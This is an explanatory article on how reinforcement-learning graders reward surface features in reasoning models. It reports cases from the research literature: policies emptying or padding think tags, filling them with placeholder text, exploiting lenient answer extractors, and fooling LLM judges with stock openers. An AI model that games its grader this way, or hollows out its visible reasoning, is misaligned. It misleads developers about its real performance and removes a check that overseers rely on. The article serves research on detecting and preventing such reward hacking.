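# Formatting and keyword shortcuts in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

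## How reinforcement learning teaches a model what its grader rewards

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers build one in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and post-training adapts it to particular tasks and to what users want. For models that work on mathematics, code or science, much of post-training is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

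Developers want correct, well-reasoned answers, but the grader checks something easier to measure, such as whether the text in a certain place matches an answer key or whether another language model replies "yes" after reading the response. The grader usually favors the answers developers want, but when it doesn't, training still reinforces whatever the grader rewards. Some graders reward a surface feature, such as a tag, a heading, an opening phrase or a single word, and the model can learn to produce that feature along with a correct answer or instead of one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a model that ended up answering problems with only an opener such as "Thought process:", which its grader marked as correct.

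### The training loop

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking an answer against a reference or a test. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a model of people's preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

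In one step of RLVR, the trainer takes a prompt, such as a competition problem, and has the policy (the model in training) write several separate responses, called rollouts. The grader gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The optimizer then makes the rollouts that scored well more likely and the others less likely, and the loop repeats with new prompts and a slightly different policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

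The optimizer can only strengthen what the policy already writes at least occasionally, because this training loop includes no worked solutions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues therefore argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) that success depends on whether the starting model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. The same limit applies to unwanted behaviour. If the policy never writes an empty phrase, the optimizer can't strengthen it, even if the grader would accept it.

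A program can compare an answer with a key only if it can find the answer, so prompts specify a fixed layout. DeepSeek-AI's template required R1-Zero to put its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and its answer between a pair of "answer" tags. For mathematics, the final result also had to appear in a specified form, such as inside a box. Prompts usually request a box with the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical instruction: "reason step by step, and put your final answer within `\boxed{}`". The checker reads only what is in the box. R1-Zero also earned a format reward for using the tags, with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer.

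### Three kinds of grader

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference. It may match strings, allow a numerical tolerance, or test whether two algebraic expressions are equal. For code, the checker runs the model's program against a set of tests. These checkers take little compute, but they apply their rules literally, so one that matches strings will reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2".

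An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to decide whether a response is correct or good. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the judge reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and outputs YES or NO; the trainer converts YES into a reward of 1 and NO into 0. A judge can grade answers in free text or odd notation that a rule can't handle, and work that has no reference answer. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues describe it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, with positive weights for properties a good response should have and negative weights for those it should not. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the trainer combines the marks into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a general move in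 post-training research from deterministic checkers to LLM judges, so judges' weaknesses matter more than they did when most training was on mathematics and code.

A process reward model, or PRM, scores each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. This feedback is finer, so one bad line need not make a long solution fail as a whole. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the trainer normalizes the step scores and credits each point in the solution with the sum of the scores for the steps that follow. A step that merely looks sound can therefore get a high score from the PRM and earn credit even when the final answer is wrong.

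DeepSeek-AI used only rule-based rewards for its reasoning tasks. Its stated reason was that neural reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy earns a high reward in ways its designers did not intend. That preference is sensible, but rule-based checkers can also fail, and many tasks have no answer that a rule can check.

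### From rewards to advantages

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm behind most of this work. It never asks whether a reward is high in absolute terms. It compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same prompt, and the result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward. The optimizer makes the rollout more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

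Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard problem. Seven are real attempts that go wrong, and the grader rejects them. The eighth is only an opening phrase, and the grader accepts it. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.354. The opening phrase gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each of the seven attempts gets −0.125 / 0.354, or about −0.35. The optimizer therefore makes the opening phrase much more likely and each real attempt slightly less likely. If the grader had accepted six of the eight responses, each of those six would have received an advantage of only about 0.54.

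| Accepted out of eight | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.463 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | none rejected |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the group size. This is the default in the machine-learning library PyTorch, and it matches the formula in Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. In that formula, an accepted response in a group of eight receives an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the grader accepts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, define GRPO with the population standard deviation, which divides by the full group size and gives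 2.65 and 0.58 for the same two cases. For any fixed group size, the choice only scales all advantages by the same factor.

The difficulty of the problem matters much more. Genuine solutions also earn rewards on an easy problem, so the empty phrase is just one of several accepted responses. It may be the only accepted response on a hard problem, which would give it more than four times the weight of a response that is one of six accepted. Lyu and colleagues use this effect to explain why an accepted exploit counts for more on hard prompts.

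The large number applies only to the single response, however, and does not make the group as a whole move the policy further. Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a group of G rollouts, k of them accepted, is a contrast between the accepted and rejected responses multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, that multiplier is 0.33 when the grader accepts one response, 0.43 when it accepts six and 0.5 when it accepts four. If a lucky phrase gets only one response accepted, that response receives all of the upward push.

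When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Such groups are common even when the grader is accurate. Bay and Yearick estimated from solve rates on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards. If the policy starts writing the accepted phrase on every rollout, all the rewards are 1, and nothing in the group trains it to go back to solving the problem.

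Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation describes a setting that turns it off and warns that the division may bias training according to how difficult a question is. Without the division, the accepted response in the example gets 0.875 when it is the only one accepted and 0.25 when it is one of six, so the gap is smaller but the lone accepted response still gets more.

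When the grader scores only the whole response, the optimizer applies the same advantage to every token (a word or a fragment of one), whether or not that token contributed to the reward. If correct solutions happen to begin with a particular phrase, training makes that phrase more likely along with the arithmetic. GRPO limits how far the policy drifts by clipping the size of each update, and it can also add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 for R1-Zero; Hugging Face sets it to zero by default, as has become common practice.

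### Which errors a policy can learn

A grader's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses it rewards, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. Rule-based checkers of final answers tend towards false negatives and LLM judges towards false positives, though not always. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. An LLM judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

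What these errors do to training depends on whether they follow a pattern. An error is random if, given that a response is right or wrong, it strikes without regard to anything else about the question or the response, as though the grader sometimes flipped a coin. An incorrect response then earns the FPR on average, and a correct one earns 1 minus the false-negative rate. The gap between them, usually written J, is

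J = 1 − FPR − false-negative rate

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. Correct responses still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones, though the difference is smaller than with an error-free grader. GRPO learns from this difference because it subtracts the group's mean reward. As long as J is above zero, training should still move in the right direction, but more slowly.

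Experiments mostly support this. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is still 0.4, so the formula does not predict the effect of random errors for every model.

A systematic error depends on a property of the question or the response, such as the format of the answer or the presence of a word. A policy can learn from such errors because it can change what it writes, but it cannot learn to trigger random errors. Egashira and colleagues showed this with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English, an extreme case of false negatives. One Qwen model they trained learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that caused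 errors in the language detector.

Systematic false positives instead reward the policy for producing whatever triggers them. The false positive rate (FPR) then depends on the policy as well as the grader. Suppose a judge's only fault is that it accepts the bare word "Solution". If 1% of the policy's incorrect responses consist of that word, the FPR is 1%, and an audit at that moment would rate the judge as excellent. Once the policy has learned to write the word every time, the FPR is 100%, though the judge has not changed. For this reason, Egashira and colleagues track both the training reward and an oracle reward, which is the score from a trusted check that is not used to train the policy. A training reward that climbs while the oracle reward stalls or falls is a sign that the policy has found such an error.

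A policy can exploit only some systematic grading errors. A wrong entry in the answer key is systematic, but it is tied to the question, which the policy cannot change. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

Surface triggers are the easiest to produce, and they come in two forms. A template shortcut is a layout or stock phrasing that earns reward without the work it is supposed to accompany, such as reasoning tags with nothing useful between them or a solution heading with no solution below it. A keyword shortcut is a word or short phrase that earns reward whether or not the response is right. The two forms overlap, so a lone "Solution" could count as either. A shortcut can also earn reward when the grader makes no mistake. For example, a format reward that accepts empty tags is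 working as its designers specified.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes formatting exploits as "feature-level" and the rewriting of tests as "environment-level", because a model that rewrites tests alters the machinery that does the grading. Template and keyword shortcuts also differ from explicit reasoning about the grader, in which a model works out in its own text what will score well. A policy can acquire such a shortcut without any reasoning of that kind, because the optimizer made a phrase more likely after it once earned a reward.

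## Rewards for tags and answer formats

A rule-based checker gives a correct answer a score of 0, the same as a wrong one, if the policy writes it in the middle of a sentence instead of between the answer tags. Base models don't use these tags consistently, so many correct answers would receive no reward early in training. Trainers therefore also reward the policy for following the format.

The required layout is much easier to produce than a solution. A policy can learn to produce the tags within a few dozen updates, and the rule that rewards them usually doesn't check whether the text between them is useful.

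### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

Much later work copies R1-Zero's equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the format reward is meant to make the thought process easier to interpret and analyze by having think tags mark where it begins and ends. DeepSeek-AI put no other constraints on the content because it wanted to observe how the reasoning developed on its own. *LMM-R1* (2025), a recipe for training small models that handle both images and text, gives a similar reason for its format reward but weights it, making the total reward α × format + accuracy.

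Developers sometimes accept a loss of accuracy to get a surface property they want. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek-AI trained R1 with an added reward equal to the share of words in the target language. The reward reduced performance slightly, but the company kept it because people found the output easier to read.

In GRPO, the format reward can dominate on problems that the policy can't solve. For example, if all eight rollouts on a hard problem have wrong answers and three use the required format, an accuracy reward alone gives every rollout 0, so the group provides no learning signal. Adding a format reward of 1 gives the three correctly formatted rollouts 1 and leaves the other five at 0. The mean is then 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.518, so the three formatted rollouts have an advantage of 1.21 and the others −0.72, and the policy learns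 only the format from this group.

Giving the format reward a smaller weight would not weaken this effect. If the reward were worth 0.1, the mean and standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, leaving the advantages unchanged. The weight does matter in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and in variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation.

Once every rollout uses the required layout, the format reward adds the same amount to each, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The format reward then matters only when a rollout breaks the layout. This works well as long as an accuracy reward remains to teach the policy something else.

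A small open test used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. When the only reward was for using answer tags, the share of responses with the tags rose from 0.438 to 0.967 in 20 steps and reached 1.000 by the end of the run. Accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.060 in those first 20 steps and finished at 0.025. By then, the eight responses in nearly every group received equal rewards, which left almost no training signal to restore accuracy.

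The opposite run rewarded any response that contained the correct number, with or without tags. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335, and use of the tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. A third run gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and format 0.3, and both improved, to 0.325 and 0.838. Each run had a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little, but a ninefold loss of accuracy is hard to put down to chance. The damage came from rewarding layout alone. (On Qwen2.5-Math models a format-only reward has raised benchmark scores, for reasons that the next section takes up.)

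### Layout without the work

Even with an accuracy reward, a policy can satisfy a format rule in many ways without serving the rule's purpose. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) listed those they saw while training 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies and the solver has to work out who is which. The models were prompted to put their reasoning between think tags and their verdict between answer tags.

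Under their early rules, some responses left out the think tags and went straight to an answer. Others included the tags but filled them by repeating the question or with a phrase such as "thinking process here". That phrase nearly copies "reasoning process here", the placeholder the prompt used to show the layout. A pattern that checks only for tags with text between them accepts the placeholder as well as actual reasoning.

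In other responses, the policy put its reasoning inside the answer tags, or gave an answer and then went back to thinking because it had not reasoned enough the first time. It also guessed repeatedly without working anything out. A puzzle with three characters has only eight possible answers, so a blind guess is right one time in eight, and several answer blocks in one response give a loosely written extractor several chances to find a match. Xie and colleagues also saw nonsense next to the answer, and correct answers arranged so that the extractor could not read them. The policy loses reward in this last case, which is one of the wrongful rejections discussed below.

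Xie and colleagues tightened the rules each time they found a problem. Every tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the thinking had to include genuine reasoning, and the conclusion had to be readable and easy to extract. They also recommend ending the prompt with the opening think tag, so that the model's first word falls inside the reasoning. A correct layout scored 1 and an incorrect one −1. A fully correct answer scored 2, a wrong one −1.5, and a missing or unreadable one −2.

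With these numbers, a correctly formatted response with a wrong answer totals −0.5, so formatting alone never brings the total above zero. But a response with broken formatting and no readable answer gets −3, so an optimizer that compares responses with one another will still favor the correctly formatted one.

Xie and colleagues call the result "nearly unhackable". A regular expression (a pattern that a program searches for in text) can count tags and check their order, which closes the loopholes that depend on misplaced or repeated blocks. It can also block known filler phrases or require a minimum length, but it can't recognize genuine reasoning. The training results in *Logic-RL* are better evidence for the claim. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 0.19 to 0.89, and responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first thousand steps. On puzzles with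 seven and eight characters, where a blind guess almost never succeeds, accuracy rose from nearly zero to 0.80 and 0.67 respectively, which a model that wrote only filler would be unlikely to achieve.

Strict layout rules also cause problems when they conflict with how a model already tends to write. Xie and colleagues first considered Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had a strong tendency to write blocks of Python code that broke the required format. They removed system prompts and penalized particular markdown styles, but the tendency mostly remained, so they chose a different model.

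### After the answer

*Logic-RL*'s rules mostly concern what comes before and inside the answer tags, but Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-Zero* that what comes after the tags can matter just as much. They trained two models, of up to a trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone, with one point for a correct answer and one for following the format. They compared two definitions of the format on the smaller model, which has 104 billion parameters.

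Format A required the reasoning tags and left the rest of the response free. Responses quickly grew longer, but the reward did not change. Tang and colleagues read the raw text and found that the model kept adding garbled text after its answer instead of stopping properly. Format B required closed tags around both the reasoning and the answer, followed immediately by the token that ends a response. Responses that did not stop properly got no credit. The trailing text disappeared, and the project used Format B in every later stage.

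Format A gave the garbled text no extra reward and no penalty. Part of the pressure towards length probably came from the optimizer. In the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues summed the loss over all tokens without dividing by the length of the response, which gives a long successful response more influence than a short one. They wanted this effect because base models tend to write too little to solve hard problems. But all the tokens in a response share its advantage, so training also reinforced any nonsense that followed a correct answer.

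Format B changed both the answer tags and the stopping rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The stopping rule is more likely to have fixed the problem, because only it rules out text after the answer.

### Tags with nothing inside them

Ring-Zero's failure was easy to notice because the reward stalled. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a failure that would not have shown up in an accuracy chart. Qwen3-8B read a research goal and two ideas for meeting it, then had to predict which idea had scored better on a benchmark. The researchers wanted it to explain its reasoning before answering. A correct prediction earned 3 points and an incorrect one lost 3. The model also gained or lost half a point for the think tag, and another half point for the marker "Answer:".

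Partway through training, Mule and colleagues' model stopped writing any reasoning and concentrated on the final prediction. It still earned the format reward because it kept the tags. They responded by penalizing responses under 600 characters and strengthening the KL penalty. The model then padded its responses by repeating three or four sentences before giving its prediction.

Mule and colleagues fixed the problem by first fine-tuning the model on written explanations of why one idea had beaten another. When they then applied reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the model kept producing coherent reasoning. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, was less successful from the same starting point. The model's reasoning shrank during training, often to a superficial remark such as that one idea was "more recent", though the descriptions gave no dates.

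On the main test set, the configuration that had lost its reasoning scored 72.7%, the one with coherent reasoning scored 71.4%, and a model fine-tuned to output only the prediction scored 77.1%. Written reasoning did not improve accuracy on this task, so the accuracy reward gave the model no incentive to reason. The format reward checked only for tags, so a blank received the same reward as an explanation. Mule and colleagues found the problem by reading the outputs.

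In the format-only test, the policy lost its ability to do the task. Here, task performance was fine, but the explanation that the developers had wanted from the tags disappeared. Anyone who relies on visible reasoning to check a model's work would lose that check, with no change in the scores to indicate it.

### How much the layout is worth

Some trainers give no reward unless the response follows the required format. In the bachelor's thesis *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta set the whole reward to zero when a response lacked the required tags. In the simplest of three schemes, a response with the tags got 0.2 for its format and another 0.8 if the answer was correct. The other two schemes added rewards for length and for avoiding repetition, and one of them also rewarded up to three phrases such as "Step 1:" or "First,".

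Pradipta trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times under each reward scheme. All the trained models used the tags nearly 100% of the time, but average accuracy on GSM8K was 48.4% under the simplest scheme, 22.8% with the length and repetition terms added, and 29.9% under the full scheme. Tag use therefore did not show which model was better at mathematics. Step phrases appeared in almost every response under the full scheme, up from 64.9% under the simplest one, which did not reward them. Accuracy was still lower under the full scheme, although the other added terms may account for the drop. When only the length and repetition terms were added, three of the five runs collapsed, and the policy learned to write long responses with little content.

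The following table shows the rewards that four schemes give for the same three outcomes. The last column shows how much of the gap between the lowest and highest scores in each row a policy can gain through layout alone.

| Scheme | Right layout, right answer | Right layout, wrong answer | Wrong layout, no readable answer | Share earned by layout alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
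| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −0.5 | −3 | 42% |
| Mule and colleagues | 4 | −2 | −4 | 25% |
| Pradipta, simplest scheme | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20% |

Giving format a smaller share of the reward reduces the incentive to settle for a well-formatted wrong answer, but it does little to prevent hollow reasoning. Mule and colleagues gave format only a quarter of the reward range, and their policy still emptied its tags because doing so reduced neither its format reward nor its accuracy.

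A trainer could also keep Pradipta's condition but drop the separate 0.2, so that only a correct answer in the correct layout is rewarded. However, early in training, a weak policy may produce no such response in a whole group and so learn nothing from it. Format rewards are meant to solve this problem, but a short round of supervised fine-tuning on well-formatted examples is probably safer.

### Correct answers that the checker rejects

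A stricter format rule rejects responses that have the right layout without any content, but it is also more likely to reject good work. Suppose the problem is "Mia buys 3 packs of 12 pencils and gives away 8. How many are left?" A policy works out that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 8 = 28, then writes "28." between the answer tags. If the rule requires an exact match with the answer key's "28", it rejects a correct answer because of the full stop.

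A strict extractor takes everything between the tags and requires an exact match with the key, so it returns 0 for "28." when the key is "28". A lenient extractor that takes the last number in the response extracts 28 and correctly returns 1. An even more lenient rule accepts the response if the reference number appears anywhere in it. Small changes to the response show where each rule fails.

| Text between the answer tags | Is the answer correct? | Exact match | Last number | Reference anywhere |
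|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28. | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 pencils from 3 packs | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 20, after the working reached 28 and then subtracted 8 again | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A group of eight rollouts might contain four correct answers, two of which end with a full stop. The strict extractor accepts only the other two, which get an advantage of 1.62. The remaining six responses get −0.54, so the optimizer penalizes the two correct answers with a full stop as much as the four wrong ones. It also teaches the policy to leave out the full stop, which only helps it earn the reward.

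The small open test audited these three kinds of extractor on 500 responses from the half-billion-parameter model, using an LLM judge as the standard. The judge marked 140 responses as correct. Extraction from the answer tags credited only 44 of these, mainly because the model often left the tags out, and wrongly accepted 2 others. The last-number rule credited 128 and wrongly accepted 5. Accepting any response that contained the reference answer credited 135 but wrongly accepted 57. A strict extractor practically needs a format reward, since without one it rejects most of the policy's correct responses.

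Even after extraction, the comparison with the answer key can fail. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured this without human labels by rewriting reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore the checker's error. Xin ran four checker configurations on variants of 4,990 reference answers and scored each only on the kinds of rewriting it was meant to handle.

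The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. A string normalizer descended from the DeepSeek-Math project accepted the most. Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face, accepted the fewest when Xin set it to read plain expressions. With its default setting, which reads LaTeX typesetting notation, Math-Verify accepted 79.9%. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. A fourth checker, which tries string matching, then numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra, accepted 87.3%. On the rest, it crashed or otherwise failed to return a verdict rather than wrongly rejecting the answer.

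Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting. For example, Math-Verify accepts `\frac{1}{2}` in this setting but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. Most of these errors should be easy to fix by cleaning the string before comparing it.

The range needs some caution because Xin generated 2,000 of the reference answers artificially, to cover notation that is rare in the source datasets. Without them, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%. Xin also ran no training, and real policies don't produce these rewrites at equal rates. The audit does show that whether an answer counts as matching the key depends on the settings, even within the same software. Boxed answers are the clearest case. The string normalizer accepted none of them, because it is meant to run after another program has removed the box, while Math-Verify's LaTeX setting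 accepted 75.1%. A trainer who uses the normalizer with a prompt that asks for boxes, and forgets the extraction step, would reject every correct boxed answer.

Lenient checkers can also accept wrong answers. The checker that tries three methods in turn allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so an answer that is off by one falls within the tolerance once the reference reaches 10,000. The checker accepted 10,001 for 10,000 and every other off-by-one answer above that threshold for which it returned a verdict. It accepted no off-by-one answers below the threshold.

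Rule-based checkers often reject correct model responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker, which found that 38.5% were correct. They also report that rule-based checkers recognize on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where answers come in more varied forms. When these checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time.

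Trainers who worry about reward hacking may prefer a checker that rejects some correct answers to one that accepts empty ones, since accepting an empty answer reinforces the wrong behavior, while rejecting a correct one only loses a useful training example. Those losses still affect performance. In one training comparison that Gupta and Joshi summarize, a policy scored 51.82 with an ordinary rule-based checker and 54.46 when the trainers corrected its wrongful rejections. Policies also adapt to the checker, for example by appending an extra box to get past Math-Verify. The choice of extractor affects evaluation as well as training, and can by itself shift a model's result on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

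## How much of a measured gain in reasoning is only formatting

A benchmark score depends partly on the extractor, so it can rise without any improvement in the answers. If a scorer reads only boxed answers, training a model to box its answers will raise its score even if it solves no more problems. Researchers can measure this part of a gain by scoring the same responses twice, once with the box-only scorer and once with one that also accepts unboxed answers.

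### Strict and lenient accuracy

Strict accuracy is the share of responses that give the right answer in the required format. Lenient accuracy is the share that reach the right answer, wherever it appears. If the model uses the format equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, then

strict accuracy ≈ lenient accuracy × share of responses in the required format

Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 30 of 100 problems but uses the required tags only 10% of the time. Its strict accuracy, which counts only correct answers in the required tags, is about 3%. If training raises tag use to 90% and changes nothing else, strict accuracy rises to 27%, although the model still solves 30 problems.

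Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, applied this split to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their reward required a correct number inside answer tags or a box. For the lenient score, they used the number in a box if there was one, then the number in the answer tags, and otherwise the last number in the response. On one word problem, the untrained model got the correct answer, 7, but failed the strict test because it left out the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tags.

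The table shows how much accuracy changed, relative to the starting model, in four of their training runs.

| Training problems | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, lenient | MATH-500, strict | MATH-500, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.23 | +0.05 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| MATH | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| Harder MATH problems | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| GSM8K and MATH mixed | +0.23 | +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.01 |

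After training on grade-school problems, strict accuracy on the competition problems in MATH-500 rose by 0.13, but lenient accuracy rose by only 0.03. About three quarters of the apparent transfer therefore came from answers the scorer could now find. The lenient changes are small enough to be chance. In a related test, the 95% confidence interval around a lenient score of 0.275 ran from 0.203 to 0.361. The difference between the strict and lenient gains is less likely to be chance, because strict accuracy rose more in every run and on both benchmarks.

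Du and colleagues then tested whether the change in format alone could produce the gain in strict accuracy. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and found that training had mostly strengthened features for step breaks, arithmetic operators and the delimiters around mathematics. Adding these features to the untrained model raised its strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.192, slightly above the trained model's 0.175. Tag use rose from 0.092 to 0.600. Lenient accuracy rose from 0.275 to 0.333, which is within the margin of error.

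Strict scoring can also make one training method look worse than another when the two are about equally good at the task. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models trained with different combinations of rewards on GSM8K. A model trained with three rewards scored 0.585 under strict parsing, and one trained with a larger set scored 0.660. When the scorer could fall back on a number elsewhere in the response, the first model scored 0.677 and the second 0.673.

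### Gains outside mathematics

Developers often test a model trained on mathematics on other subjects and treat a higher score as evidence that its reasoning has transferred. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested this interpretation on released models, comparing each base model with a version trained from it by reinforcement learning. Lyu scored their outputs with extractors copied from public code, then with a single extractor that accepted an explicitly stated answer in a box or in the text. The format gain is the part of the improvement that disappears under the second extractor.

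Over 500 questions from the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the trained model scored 30.6 points higher than the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, when the extractor read only boxed answers, and 9.8 points higher when it also read answers stated in a sentence. On one question from the benchmark, about a runner's average speed, the base model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but the extractor that read only boxes credited only the trained model.

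Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors. It was only 4.0 points when Lyu's extractor was applied to the same outputs, so 82% of the reported gain was formatting. Lyu's own extractor could have biased this result, but language models that read a sample of the responses without knowing which model had written them put the share at 77%.

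The 82% figure doesn't apply to every model or benchmark. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both versions of the models boxed nearly every answer that the second extractor could read, so extractors that read only boxes showed almost no format gain. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe also showed almost none. The figure doesn't describe the scores that the models' developers published either, because Lyu generated new outputs with two prompts of his own.

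### Prompts and baselines

A poor choice of prompt can inflate a measured gain by lowering the base model's score. When Lyu's prompt included an instruction to box the answer, base models used boxes more often, and formatting accounted for 79% of the gain, compared with 86% under a prompt without that instruction.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the Qwen2.5 base models, which most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had used, reason well without a prompt template (the fixed wording and markup placed around each question). It suggested that their pretraining might be the reason. If an unfamiliar template lowers a base model's performance, some of the later improvement from reinforcement learning only recovers that loss.

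Comparing a trained model with its base model is fairer when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples. Du and colleagues found that such examples raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.396 to 0.748, while the trained model scored 0.760 without them. Training therefore gained 36 points over the base model without examples, but about 1 point over the base model with them. On MATH-500, the examples reduced the gain from 25 points to 16. A better prompt could achieve nearly all of the gain from training on the easier GSM8K problems, but well under half of it on the harder MATH-500 problems.

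### Rewarding format and length instead of answers

If models mostly learn format early in training, a reward that ignores whether the answer is correct should produce much of the same improvement. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested this and started a long dispute about what these gains mean. On MATH-500, rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong, gave about half the gain of rewarding correct answers, according to Lyu's summary.

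Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, compared three rewards for the same base models. The first checked the answer against a key. The second gave 1 point if a symbolic mathematics program could parse the final answer, whether or not it was right. The third added a score for length, which depends on x, the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and on p, the preferred fraction:

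length score = 1 − (1 − x/p)² when x is at most p

length score = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² when x is above p

With p set to 0.5 and a maximum of 3,072 tokens, the length score peaks at 1 for a response of 1,536 tokens. A well-formatted response of that length therefore earns 2 points in total. A well-formatted response of 768 tokens earns 1.75, and one that runs to the limit earns 0. A badly formatted response earns at most 0. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

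| Base model | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

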